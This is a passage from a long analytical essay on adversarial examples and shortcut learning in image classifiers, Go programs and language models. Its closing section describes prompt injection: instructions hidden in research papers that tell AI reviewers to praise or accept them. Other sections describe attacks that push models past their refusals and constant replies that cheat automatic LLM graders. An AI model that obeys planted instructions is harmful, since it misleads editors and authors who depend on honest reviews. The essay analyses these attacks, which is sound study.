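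The explanation is exact for weighted sums but only roughly right for deep networks. If it held strictly, a network would behave like one fixed weighted sum all the way from the original picture to the altered one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by following the straight line between the two. The line crossed many regions, in each of which the network computed a different weighted sum, and it crossed more of them than lines in random directions did. Many small changes evidently do add up in deep networks, but not in the tidy way that Goodfellow and colleagues supposed. Theorists are still working on how general the weakness is, and one recent paper puts its answer in its title, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). (Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over a picture, were for years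 the standard design for image recognition.)

Szegedy and colleagues also found that pictures altered to fool one network often fooled others, even ones with a different number of layers or trained on different examples. Between 2 and 87 percent of the digits altered for one classifier also fooled another, depending on the pair. An attacker with no access to a system can therefore practise on a substitute, which matters for the critics' third premise, that someone with a motive will find a way in.

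An attacker can also fool a classifier without editing image files. The philosopher Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, describes stickers that made a classifier read a stop sign as a yield sign, and patterned spectacles that made face-recognition software identify a 40-year-old man as the actress Milla Jovovich 87 percent of the time. The designers of the spectacles had full access to the software's parameters, which most people trying to impersonate someone do not have.

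### Missing concepts or fragile features?

Goodfellow and colleagues drew much the same conclusion as the critics. They wrote that the results suggest classifiers "are not learning the true underlying concepts that determine the correct output label". They compared what the classifiers had learned to a Potemkin village, whose false fronts look like real buildings only from the usual road.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed a different diagnosis. Since training favours anything that predicts the label, a classifier will also use patterns that people cannot see. Suppose the label y is either +1 or −1, and a feature f is any number computed from a picture x. The feature is useful if

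E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

which means that, on average over all pictures, f tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if it still does so after an attacker has made the worst change δ that the rules allow:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A feature that passes the first test and fails the second is useful but non-robust. It carries information about what is in an ordinary photograph, but an attacker can reverse it with a change too small to notice.

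To find out whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nearly all the labels look wrong to a person, such as a dog labelled "cat". They started with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. For each picture, they chose a class at random, altered the pixels very slightly until an ordinary network put the picture in that class, and then labelled it with that class. They trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on ordinary pictures with the correct labels.

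The new network scored 63.3 percent, compared with 95.3 percent for the same network design trained on the normal data. If the alterations were meaningless noise that happened to fool the first network, the new one should have learned nothing useful and scored about 10 percent, the rate for guessing.

The alterations might have added a trace of visible cat to the dog pictures, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that such leakage can account for a small part of the score. They also ran a version that gave all the altered pictures from one class the same wrong label. If every altered dog is labelled "cat", a network that learns what dogs visibly look like will call real dogs cats, so leakage of visible features can only lower the score. That network still scored 43.7 percent. On a set of larger photographs, the first version gave 87.9 percent and the second 64.4 percent, compared with 96.6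 percent for normal training.

I think of this as the most informative experiment in the whole literature on fooled classifiers, but its scope is limited.

Ilyas and colleagues claim that non-robust features cause some adversarial examples, not all. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for the rest, which exploit blind spots in one network's weights rather than real features of the data. It is also unclear how alien non-robust features are to people. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the alterations computed for many networks and found shapes that people could recognise, including a frog. Noise specific to each network had apparently hidden them.

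The two diagnoses are closer than they first appear. A non-robust feature is like e-rater's long words. It predicts "dog" in ordinary photographs, but adding it to a photograph of a ship does not produce a dog. The classifier lacks some understanding in the functional sense, since it cannot tell a change in the feature from a change in the animal. Ilyas and colleagues rule out only the idea that classifiers respond to patterns that are not in the data.

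They also trace much of the problem to the data. When they rebuilt the training pictures to keep only the features that an already robust network used, ordinary training produced a much more robust classifier. Research at MIT also points to the data, in a case with no attacker. According to the World Economic Forum's *When AI tries to make sense of nonsense*, networks trained on CIFAR-10 made confident predictions even when 95 percent of the picture was missing and a person could not interpret the rest. The remaining parts, such as bits of border, were valid clues in that dataset, so a normal accuracy test could not reveal that the networks relied on them.

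### What is the classifier detecting?

The philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, question whether a fooled classifier has made a mistake. They imagine a program, StopSignDetector, that blinks a light when it receives a photograph of a stop sign. It was trained on one pile of pictures with stop signs and one without. The training guarantees only that the program responds to some property, S, that most pictures in the first pile have and most in the second lack. S is probably a very complicated relation among pixel values. If an attacker alters a picture of a stop sign and the light stays off, the picture still shows a stop sign but lacks S. The program was therefore wrong if it was detecting stop signs, but right if it was detecting S.

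This view is useful because it lets adversarial examples test whether a program is detecting stop signs or S. Ordinary test pictures cannot show this, since the two occur together in them. In the relabelling experiment, features that no person could see carried over to test pictures that were not in the network's training data, so the match between S and stop signs is a stable fact about photographs of that kind. It gives good grounds for relying on the program until somebody has a reason to alter the signs. Cappelen and Dever therefore go too far when they also argue that the match is a coincidence of the training pictures and gives no reason to rely on the program in new cases.

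Buckner also asks whether such features are real properties of the world that people miss or artefacts, by which he means by-products of the way networks process pictures. His example of an artefact is lens flare. A flare in a photograph shows where the light was coming from, so it is useful for prediction, but there was no bright disc in the scene itself. His example of a real property that people miss is the colouring of certain birds, whose plumage looks dull to us but vivid to birds with a fourth type of colour receptor.

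We cannot tell which is which from accuracy, because both kinds predict well. Buckner compares this to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue", which he defined as green before some future time and blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence supports both generalisations equally, and something else has to explain why we expect emeralds to stay green. W. V. Quine answered that evolution had tuned our sense of similarity to properties worth tracking. Networks have no such history, and Buckner thinks they might start from different properties and sometimes do better, for example in predicting how proteins fold.

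Buckner suggests three ways to tell artefacts from real features. Researchers can find out which design choices produce a feature, check whether very different methods detect the same one, and intervene on it. Buckner used to get a visual migraine, with a jagged arc across his field of vision, whenever he cycled through a particular German forest on a sunny day. The arc predicted the forest perfectly, but stopping it with medicine would not have changed the trees.

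The distinction may matter a great deal for science, but it matters less for whether a system can be gamed, because an attacker can exploit either kind of feature. For example, a bird's ultraviolet markings would be real, but someone could still paint them on a decoy.

### Are people immune?

These examples are persuasive largely because people do not fall for them. When a person sees a panda and the network outputs "gibbon", the person's understanding seems to explain the difference. Several groups of researchers have tested whether people are really unaffected.

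In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) added a layer to each of ten networks that blurred its input roughly as the eye does, then altered pictures to fool all ten at once. They showed each picture to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and had them choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The alterations changed pixel values by up to 32 steps on a 255-step scale, so people could see them on close inspection, but with unlimited time they generally still gave the right answer.

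Any clutter might cause mistakes at that speed, so Elsayed and colleagues also showed people pictures in which only the alteration was turned upside down. Flipping the alteration kept its size and texture but made it almost harmless to networks. In the cat-and-dog task, 22 of 35 participants did worse with the original alteration than with the flipped one. In another test, the picture showed neither of the options people could choose, such as an aeroplane altered towards "dog". People still chose the targeted class more often than chance.

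In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report that the adversarial pictures raised the error rate of what appear to be the same 38 participants by between 4 and 9 percentage points over the inverted control. The team then dropped the time limit and used much smaller changes, of 2 to 16 steps. Participants saw two versions of the same picture, say an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and had to choose the more cat-like. Nearly 400 participants took part, and their choices matched the networks' answers 55 to 57 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

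With changes of only 2 steps, people chose the targeted version 52 percent of the time. A network that was not used to make the pictures chose it 85.3 percent of the time. The comparison is reasonably fair, because the attack was not designed around that network or the human brain. Both results were above the 50 percent expected by chance, the people's by 2 points and the network's by about 35. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked what a single picture showed, participants made few errors even with changes of 16 steps.

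Psychologists disagree about whether people can guess which wrong label a network will give an image. *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, by Zhou and Firestone, reported that people often could, even when the image looked like nonsense. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement between people and networks was weak and variable. Much of it seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial cues such as colour, and it fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for the choice of images and answer options.

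So these alterations affect people only slightly, whereas they overturn a network's answer. It is less clear why people resist them. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that the brain's many feedback connections, which their networks lacked, might make people more robust given time. They also suggest that people might be just as vulnerable to alterations designed for a brain, which nobody can compute because nobody has access to a brain's parameters. The experiments cannot rule this out, and people are certainly easy to deceive in other ways, including with words.

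### Go programs that lose to weak players

A Go program can train on millions of games against itself with winning as its only target, and the rules determine who has won. If the program can still be fooled, the cause can't be a carelessly chosen proxy for the goal, as it might be for an image classifier, whose training labels are people's judgements.

KataGo is a freely available Go program that plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. The attacker won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs can beat the attacker. It won by steering the game into a kind of position that KataGo badly misjudged. The same approach worked against other strong Go programs, and a human expert learned to use it without a computer's help.

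This differs slightly from gaming in the sense used so far, because the aim of a game is to win and the attacker did win. But the wins do not reflect the skill that normally produces them. They also illustrate Mitchell's warning about test scores, because KataGo earned its record in positions that competent players reach, and the attacker looked for other positions.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developers had added examples of the losing positions to its training, and the researchers tried repeated rounds of attack and retraining, as well as a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the attacks already known, but newly trained attackers still won 91 percent of games against the developers' defence, 81 percent against repeated retraining and 78 percent against the different network. Most of the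 new attackers' methods exploited variations of the original weakness.

That last detail is some of the better evidence that these programs fail because they lack understanding. A player who understood why one such position was lost would recognise the next, whereas the retrained programs mostly learned to handle the versions they had seen. It also shows that playing well on average does little to protect a program from being exploited, since KataGo was superhuman throughout.

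### How robust can image classifiers become?

The main defence for image classifiers resembles the second one for Go. In adversarial training, the classifier trains on altered pictures with their correct labels, and the alterations are recomputed as the classifier changes. In symbols, training chooses the parameters θ that make

E[ max over δ of L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

as small as possible, where L is the error on one picture and the maximum runs over every change the rules allow. Goodfellow and colleagues used an early version in 2014. It cut the error rate of a digit classifier on their altered pictures from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. Training with random noise of the same size barely helped, which is what the coin-tossing arithmetic would lead one to expect.

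Later attacks were much stronger, and progress against them has been slow. The usual test uses CIFAR-10, lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and applies a standard set of attacks. Bartoldson and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), reached 74 percent accuracy on this test, about 3 points better than the previous record. The best classifiers scored close to 100 percent on unaltered pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues also measured how robustness grows with model size and the amount of training data, and used the resulting formula to predict that it would level off at around 90 percent.

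They then showed people some of the altered pictures that had fooled their best classifier, and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90 percent. Some of the pictures no longer showed what their labels claimed. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels across, so a change of 8 steps per value can be enough to make an already blurry bird unrecognizable. The fair target for a classifier is therefore about 90 percent rather than 100, which left a gap of roughly 16 points in 2024. The human study was small, so the estimate is rough.

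Even a classifier that closed the gap would be robust only to the changes that the contest's rules allow. A bound of 8 steps per value does not cover stickers or patterned spectacles, which change a few pixels a great deal. The same limit applies to methods that can prove a classifier's answer will not change within a stated bound. Making a classifier robust can also lower its accuracy on ordinary pictures, because it has to give up features that were helping it. Ilyas and colleagues show that this trade-off is not inevitable in every task, but they regard adversarial training as a way to impose a human preference about which features count.

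Some evidence suggests that the preference changes what a network learns. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that the weights of their adversarially trained network were more localised and easier to interpret. Veerabadran and colleagues cite work in which networks became more robust when they trained on more data, learned several tasks at once, or represented depth and separate objects explicitly. Several of these changes make a network depend more on the things in the picture and less on incidental patterns in the pixels, though none was an attempt to make the network understand what it sees.

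## What do language models' errors show about their grasp of meaning?

Programs that work with text have weaknesses much like those of image classifiers. In 2017, Jia and Liang tested sixteen programs that answered questions about short passages. They added to each passage a sentence that resembled the question but did not affect the answer. If the question was about a quarterback in one championship, for example, the new sentence might name another quarterback in a different championship. The programs' average score fell from 75 to 36 percent. Two years later, McCoy and colleagues examined programs that judge whether one sentence implies another. In the training data, a sentence usually implied another made of the same words, so the programs had learned to answer yes whenever the words matched. They judged that "the doctor was paid by the actor" implies "the doctor paid the actor".

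The biases in the Winograd schemas gave programs a similar shortcut. In one schema, a tree crashes through the roof of a house, and the program must identify what the speaker now has to get repaired. Ananya notes in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* that language models are trained on far more text about repairing roofs than about repairing trees, so a model could pick the roof without understanding what happened. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues altered the schemas until they no longer made sense and tested a language model on them. The model still chose the expected answer at least 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

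Those programs only had to choose an answer. A chat assistant can also explain a concept, and teachers usually take a good explanation as a sign that a student understands.

### Correct definitions, wrong examples

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, clearly explained what an ABAB rhyme scheme is. When they asked it to write in that scheme, it produced words that did not rhyme. When they asked whether the words rhymed, it correctly said no. The researchers named this combination "potemkin understanding", after the false-fronted villages that Goodfellow and colleagues also alluded to.

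Their argument starts from exams, in which an examiner asks a few questions and concludes from the answers that a student understands a concept. This usually works with people because they misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question will reveal the mistake.

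To make this exact, let X be the set of all pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples of it. An interpretation is a function f that gives each text in X a 1 if it is a valid use of the concept and a 0 if it is not. The correct interpretation is f*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone set S is a minimal set of texts for which the following is true:

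if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A person who answers every keystone question correctly must have the correct interpretation. Suppose people hold only three views of what a haiku is: a poem of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, a poem of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, or any poem of three lines. Then a single poem of 5, 8 and 5 syllables is a keystone set, because only people with the first view will reject it.

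A language model might hold interpretations that no person would. It has potemkin understanding if

f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f*

For example, a model might reject the 5-8-5 poem and still accept a 5-9-5 one. Keystone questions written for people are a valid test of models if models can misunderstand a concept only in the ways people can. Otherwise the questions, like e-rater's features, are a good guide to what they are supposed to measure among the people they were designed for, but perhaps a poor guide elsewhere.

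Mancoridis and colleagues measured how often this happens with seven models from 2024 and early 2025. They chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Each model defined each concept, and the researchers marked 211 of the 224 definitions (94.2 percent) correct. They then gave the models three tasks that involved using the concepts, and counted the results only where the model had defined the concept correctly.

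| Task | What the model had to do | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Say whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | about 27.5% |
| Generate | Write an example that meets set conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Change an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 0.40 | 40% |

The first failure rate is double the share of wrong answers. Classification questions have only two possible answers, so a coin toss would get half of them wrong, and the researchers doubled the error rate to make 1 mean "no better than chance". The doubled figure can be read as the share of questions a model guessed, if we suppose that it knew the answers to the rest and got half of its guesses wrong.

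Critics complain that the doubling inflates the result. The models got nearly three-quarters of the classification questions right, but many readers will take the doubled error rate of 0.55 to mean that they got most of them wrong. The doubling is a reasonable correction for lucky guesses, but it fits badly with the paper's own theory. A model with a consistent misconception is not guessing, so its plain error rate is easier to interpret.

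A more serious problem is that nobody measured how people do on the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues show examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make, but they do not report how often people who can define a concept go on to misuse it. Students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so a definition is a doubtful test of understanding even for humans. To address this objection, the researchers ran a further analysis in which models also had to classify several examples correctly to pass the test. The models' answers to later questions improved only modestly. This makes it less likely that the choice of test explains the result, but we still don't know how people would score.

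The tasks also differ greatly in what they require. In game theory, a model might have to invent a three-by-three table of payoffs, all different, with exactly four Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where no player can do better without another doing worse. Someone who fully understood Pareto optimality could still get this wrong without pencil and paper. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory, whereas Claude 3.5 failed none of those on psychological biases. In the classification task, the models did worst on psychological biases, where they had to judge whether the writer of a Reddit post showed, say, "naive cynicism". The correct answer was the majority view of three psychologists, and experts may also disagree on some of the cases counted as the models' errors.

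A second experiment avoids many of these difficulties. Each model wrote examples and non-examples of a concept, then judged its own work in a separate conversation. A consistent but mistaken idea of the concept would not explain a model's disagreement with itself. On the doubled scale, the rate of disagreement was 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.61 for Claude 3.5, but 0.04 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.03 for o3-mini. The last two are reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Some ordinary models were also fairly consistent, such as Gemini 2.0, which had a rate of 0.09.

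A model could be consistent in this experiment and inconsistent elsewhere. In another test, models answered questions they had written themselves and then marked the answers, along with versions containing a deliberate mistake. o3-mini scored 0.66 and GPT-4o scored 0.46, where higher is worse. Mancoridis and colleagues call these figures a lower bound on misunderstanding, since a disagreement means either the answer or the mark was wrong. That assumes every wrong answer or mark comes from misunderstanding the concept, rather than from a slip or a misread instruction.

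### Irrelevant clauses in arithmetic problems

In one math problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. How many kiwis does he have? The answer is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller ones and answered 185.

The problem comes from *GSM-Symbolic*, by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024). They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of school arithmetic problems, into templates that could each generate 50 versions with different names and numbers. For their hardest test, they added a clause that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer. Every model they tested did worse. Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini fell from 80.7 percent correct to 18.0, GPT-4o from 94.9 to 63.1, and o1-preview, an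 early reasoning model, from 92.7 to 77.4.

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models turn statements into operations without understanding them. For example, the word "discount" tended to make a model multiply, regardless of context. It generally did not help a model ignore the irrelevant fact to show it eight worked solutions to other versions of the same question, none of which used that fact. On this account, the irrelevant clause works like the extra sentence that Jia and Liang used, and the model subtracts because the clause matches a pattern that usually calls for subtraction.

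The paper also reported that most models did worse when only the names and numbers changed, but this result is less secure. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) tested 20 of the original models again. It used statistics that allowed for some of the 100 questions being harder than others, because fifty versions of one question are not fifty independent pieces of evidence. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, and allowing for this removed the effect in four of those eight.

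The remaining failures had different causes. One model, phi-2, no longer showed the drop when it wrote a short computer program to do the arithmetic, so it could apparently set up the problems but not do the sums. Google's gemma-2b did better when the prompt made it list the known quantities first. Długosz and colleagues found that repeating patterns from the training data seemed the best explanation for only two models. All 20 models were small and are now old, and the re-analysis did not cover irrelevant clauses.

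*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on questions with irrelevant clauses, using the newer models GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released those questions, so Opus wrote new ones. On 945 of these, accuracy fell by almost as much as in the original paper. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each added clause was irrelevant, and approved only 117 of the questions. On those, the models' scores fell by at most 2 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

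According to the post, the models were making a sensible guess about what the questioner meant. People seldom mention facts for no reason, least of all in an arithmetic problem. If someone says that three of a player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers", it is reasonable to change the total. Some of the original questions are misleading in the same way. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and the word "if" suggests that the donation matters.

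The filter may have made the test too easy. Because a language model did the filtering, it probably removed many of the clauses most likely to mislead language models, whether or not a person would find them ambiguous. A second check, by Opus, kept 36 percent of the clauses instead of 12, and there was still no detectable drop. This is some reassurance, but Opus was also one of the models being tested. A better experiment would have people both judge the clauses and solve the problems. It would also need more than 117 questions, which are too few to rule out a drop of a few points.

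The post also says that the 2024 findings no longer describe the best models, but its results suggest that the improvement came more from the choice of questions than from two years of progress. GPT-4o, which was in the original experiment, did well too once the ambiguous clauses were removed.

Neither experiment separates the effect of a clause's meaning from the effect of its presence. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) does this by matching each irrelevant clause with another that has the same numbers and length but doesn't suggest a calculation. If a model makes more mistakes with the first clause than with the second, the difference must come from how it reads the clause. Length alone seems to do little harm, since padding the problems with filler changed accuracy by less than 2 percentage points.

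Whether a model's response to an added clause is foolish or reasonable makes little difference to someone gaming the system. If a remark leads a claims-processing model to raise a payment, the claimant gains either way. But the right fix depends on why the model raised it. A model that misinterprets the remark needs better training, while one that draws a sensible conclusion from it needs some way to check whether the remark is true or relevant.

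### Sentence templates and empty answers

Ambiguity cannot explain every case of this kind. In 2025, Shaib and colleagues studied sentence templates, meaning recurring sequences of parts of speech. If training questions about geography often follow one template, a model may learn to associate that template with geography. A model that answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" may then give the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which follows the template but means nothing.

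One could defend that answer as a charitable guess at what the questioner meant, but the opposite failure is harder to defend. In that case, a model that can answer a question correctly does worse when the same question is put in a template from another subject. Shaib and colleagues found signs of this problem in GPT-4o and in one of Meta's Llama 4 models. They also found that some models complied with requests they normally refused when the wording followed a template associated with harmless subjects, so an attacker could use such templates to get around refusals.

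Language models have also made errors in other tests when the wording changed but the meaning did not. Ananya reports that Arakelyan and colleagues asked six models whether one sentence implied another, then asked again with the second sentence slightly reworded. For instance, "Sweat built up upon his face" might become "The sweat had built up on his face". The researchers used only pairs that the model had classified correctly the first time, and only rewordings that both people and a copy of the model rated as equivalent to the original. On sentences from outside the training data, the models changed as many as 58 percent of their decisions.

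The closest parallel to e-rater is a language model that grades other models' answers. Researchers use such graders because they are much cheaper than people. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng and colleagues, 2024) showed that a program that gave the same reply to every question could come near the top of popular rankings. Zhao and colleagues reported in 2025 that some graders marked an answer correct when it contained only a phrase that typically introduces a solution, which is far less text than the page BABEL had to produce.

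Like e-rater, these graders had learned what tends to accompany a good answer. But a modern language model, unlike e-rater, can usually tell an empty answer from a full one if someone asks it directly. A model that has an ability may not use it in every task that requires it.

### When is an error a sign of missing understanding?

In the 1960s, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what speakers know about their language, from performance, how they use that knowledge on a particular occasion. Tiredness, distraction and limited memory affect performance. A person who understands long multiplication will still make mistakes when she multiplies five-digit numbers in her head, but we don't conclude from this that she doesn't understand multiplication.

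Language models make similar mistakes. Ananya describes experiments in which Dziri and colleagues gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 multiplication problems of increasing length. The models were perfect with one- and two-digit numbers but got hardly any answers right with four- and five-digit ones. This alone could be a failure of performance, but Dziri's team also looked at the intermediate steps and found that a model sometimes reached the correct answer by steps that were completely wrong. That is much better evidence of memorisation, because a limit on memory can explain why someone who knows the method gets the wrong answer, but not how wrong steps lead to the right one.

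The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf argue that researchers often forget the distinction when they test machines. They describe two kinds of anthropocentric bias, the habit of treating human minds as the standard for all others. The first is to assume that a model that fails a test must lack the ability being tested, and to overlook other possible causes of the failure. The second is to deny that a model has an ability because it does the task differently from people, even when its method works in general.

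One of the clearest examples of the first bias comes from research on grammar. In an earlier study, models did worse than people on sentences with several clauses nested inside one another. Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions and practice, but the models had not. When he gave the models a short prompt with some examples, they did better than the people had.

Sometimes the obstacle is the way a model takes in text. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) explains that a program first cuts the text into fragments called tokens, so that "unhappiness" might become "un", "h" and "appiness". Because the model receives tokens instead of letters or sounds, it has to learn from other evidence how many syllables a word has and what it rhymes with. This may explain why a model can define a haiku or a rhyme scheme and then fail to produce one,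 much as a deaf person might understand what a rhyme is and still misjudge whether two words rhyme. The use of tokens would not explain the failures in game theory.

Another obstacle is the order in which a model processes text. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that models answer more accurately if the user includes the whole prompt twice. The second copy adds no information, so the models must already have had what they needed to answer some of the questions they got wrong. Repetition probably helps because a model processes each word using only the words before it, so a second copy lets it interpret the beginning of the prompt using the end. When the models worked step by step, repetition made a clear difference in only 6 of 28 tests, improving results in 5 and worsening them in 1. The paper points out that written reasoning often begins by repeating the question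 anyway.

Keller and Eisenmann discuss a case that at first looks like a clear failure of understanding. Psychologists test whether young children can follow other people's beliefs by telling them, for instance, about someone who finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". A child who understands will say that the person expects chocolate. GPT-3.5 passed tests of this kind. In 2023 Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, but the model still often said that the person expected chocolate. It seemed to have learned how such stories usually end.

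In 2025, Pi and colleagues examined the errors more closely. Many of them disappeared when the researchers spelled out what the change implied, for example that a person can see what is inside a transparent bag. Given the relevant fact, the models could often work out what the person believed, but they had failed to infer that fact from the word "transparent".

This result still shows a failure of understanding, because knowing what transparency implies is part of understanding the story, and a person would not need the hint. But the failure is much more specific than having no grasp of beliefs, and it suggests a different remedy.

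Something might always have kept a model from showing its competence, so this defence could excuse any failure unless it is tested. Its proponents can test it by naming the obstacle, removing it and checking whether the error goes away. Lampinen did this with practice, and Długosz and colleagues did it with arithmetic. If the error persists after every reasonable attempt of this kind, that is good evidence that the ability is missing. Successes need the same scrutiny. Keller and Eisenmann note that GPT-4 had probably seen many standard tests of belief during training, and that it scored about 10 percentage points below people on a set that researchers wrote from scratch.

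Keller and Eisenmann oppose the view that language models merely memorise patterns because they are trained to predict the next word. They think it misunderstands what optimisation can produce, and they want a discussion that acknowledges the differences between models and people without ruling out machine cognition in advance. The evidence on whether models can reason about beliefs fits this approach better than a simple yes or no. In one study, GPT-4 solved about as many new false-belief stories as six-year-old children did. In another, large models passed a harder standard test but often failed when researchers reworded it. A graded account can describe both results by specifying which changes a model copes with.

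A model's competence offers only limited protection against gaming. Suppose a model understands arithmetic but gets an answer wrong whenever a certain kind of clause appears. Millière and Rathkopf would be right to say that the model has the ability, but anyone who can add the clause can still get a wrong answer out of it, just as a pickpocket can rob someone who understands theft but is looking the other way. Failures of performance are therefore enough to support the strong version of the critics' conclusion, that people can exploit a system in practice, but not enough to support their explanation that the system lacks understanding.

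### What has changed in newer models

Companies have since replaced the models behind the Potemkin figures several times. Even among those models, o3-mini's low rate of self-contradiction suggested that written reasoning helps with some of these failures. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), whose tests include GPT-5 and Claude models, reports a similar benefit on tests about other people's beliefs. Models have also made some progress on irrelevant clauses, even on the original questions, where the reasoning model o1-preview lost about 15 percentage points in 2024, compared with about 32 for GPT-4o.

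Abstract concepts remain difficult for many open-weight models, which anyone can download. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) tested recent open-weight reasoning models on puzzles made of small coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a change and has to apply the same rule to a new grid. Each group of puzzles is built around one simple concept, such as the difference between inside and outside. Average accuracy ranged from about 4 to 66 percent on concepts that describe a property or relation, and was lower throughout, at about 4 to 61 percent, on concepts that involve an action. The researchers left out companies' proprietary models to make the work reproducible, so these scores do not show what the strongest systems can do.

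Leading commercial models have also reportedly failed at simple reasoning. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, the blogger chorrocks wrote in May 2026 that most models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, still failed a short test of this kind. The first round had only twenty runs on nine systems, so it is weak evidence of how often such failures happen. The failures do fit the pattern in the arithmetic experiments, where models that solve nearly all the standard problems can still get an easy one wrong when it contains an unexpected detail.

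## Why do language models obey instructions planted in what they read?

In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that some researchers had hidden instructions for language models in papers they had posted online. Readers could not see the instructions on the page, but a model given the file would receive them with the rest of the text. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, counted 18 such papers. Ten had instructions to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three specified most of the review, including the trivial weaknesses to mention. According to The Decoder, most of the papers came from computer science departments, at 14 universities in eight countries.

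This is a harmless-looking case of prompt injection, which means placing text in material that a language model reads so that the model treats the text as an instruction. It is also gaming in the sense used so far, because it improves the review without improving the research. Unlike BABEL, prompt injection exploits an ability that simpler programs lack, which is working out what a request asks for. E-rater could not have obeyed a request for a high mark, since the request would only have been a few more words to count.

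It is unclear how well the hidden messages worked. Lin cites an experiment in which planted text raised average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. But in Lin's own test, the messages made no difference when the user had asked for criticism. According to Academica's *Researchers embedded AI prompts in preprints to secure favourable reviews*, Nature noted that nobody knows how often AI reviewers act on such messages.

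Some authors said they planted the instructions to catch lazy reviewers who use AI. Lin replies that someone setting a real trap would request something that helps nobody, such as a review of a different paper, whereas these authors all requested praise. Publishers' inconsistent rules did not help, since Elsevier bans AI from peer review while Springer Nature allows some use of it.

### One stream of text

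When a reviewer gives a paper to a chat assistant, the software joins the company's standing instructions, the reviewer's request and the paper into one sequence of tokens, and the model generates its reply from the whole sequence. Developers add markers that show where each part came from, and they train models to give some sources more authority than others. But the markers are also tokens in that sequence, and nothing guarantees that the model will treat the parts differently. It has to infer where each instruction came from and whether that source has the authority to give it.

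Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, conclude that models make this inference mainly from how text sounds rather than from its label. The sound of a request is a shortcut in the sense used earlier. A request that sounds like the user normally comes from the user, but other people can write the same way.

Older software had a similar problem. In the 1990s, attackers found they could type database commands into a field on a web page and the database would run them. Programmers call this SQL injection, after the language of the commands. They eventually fixed it by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database can never run the text as a command.

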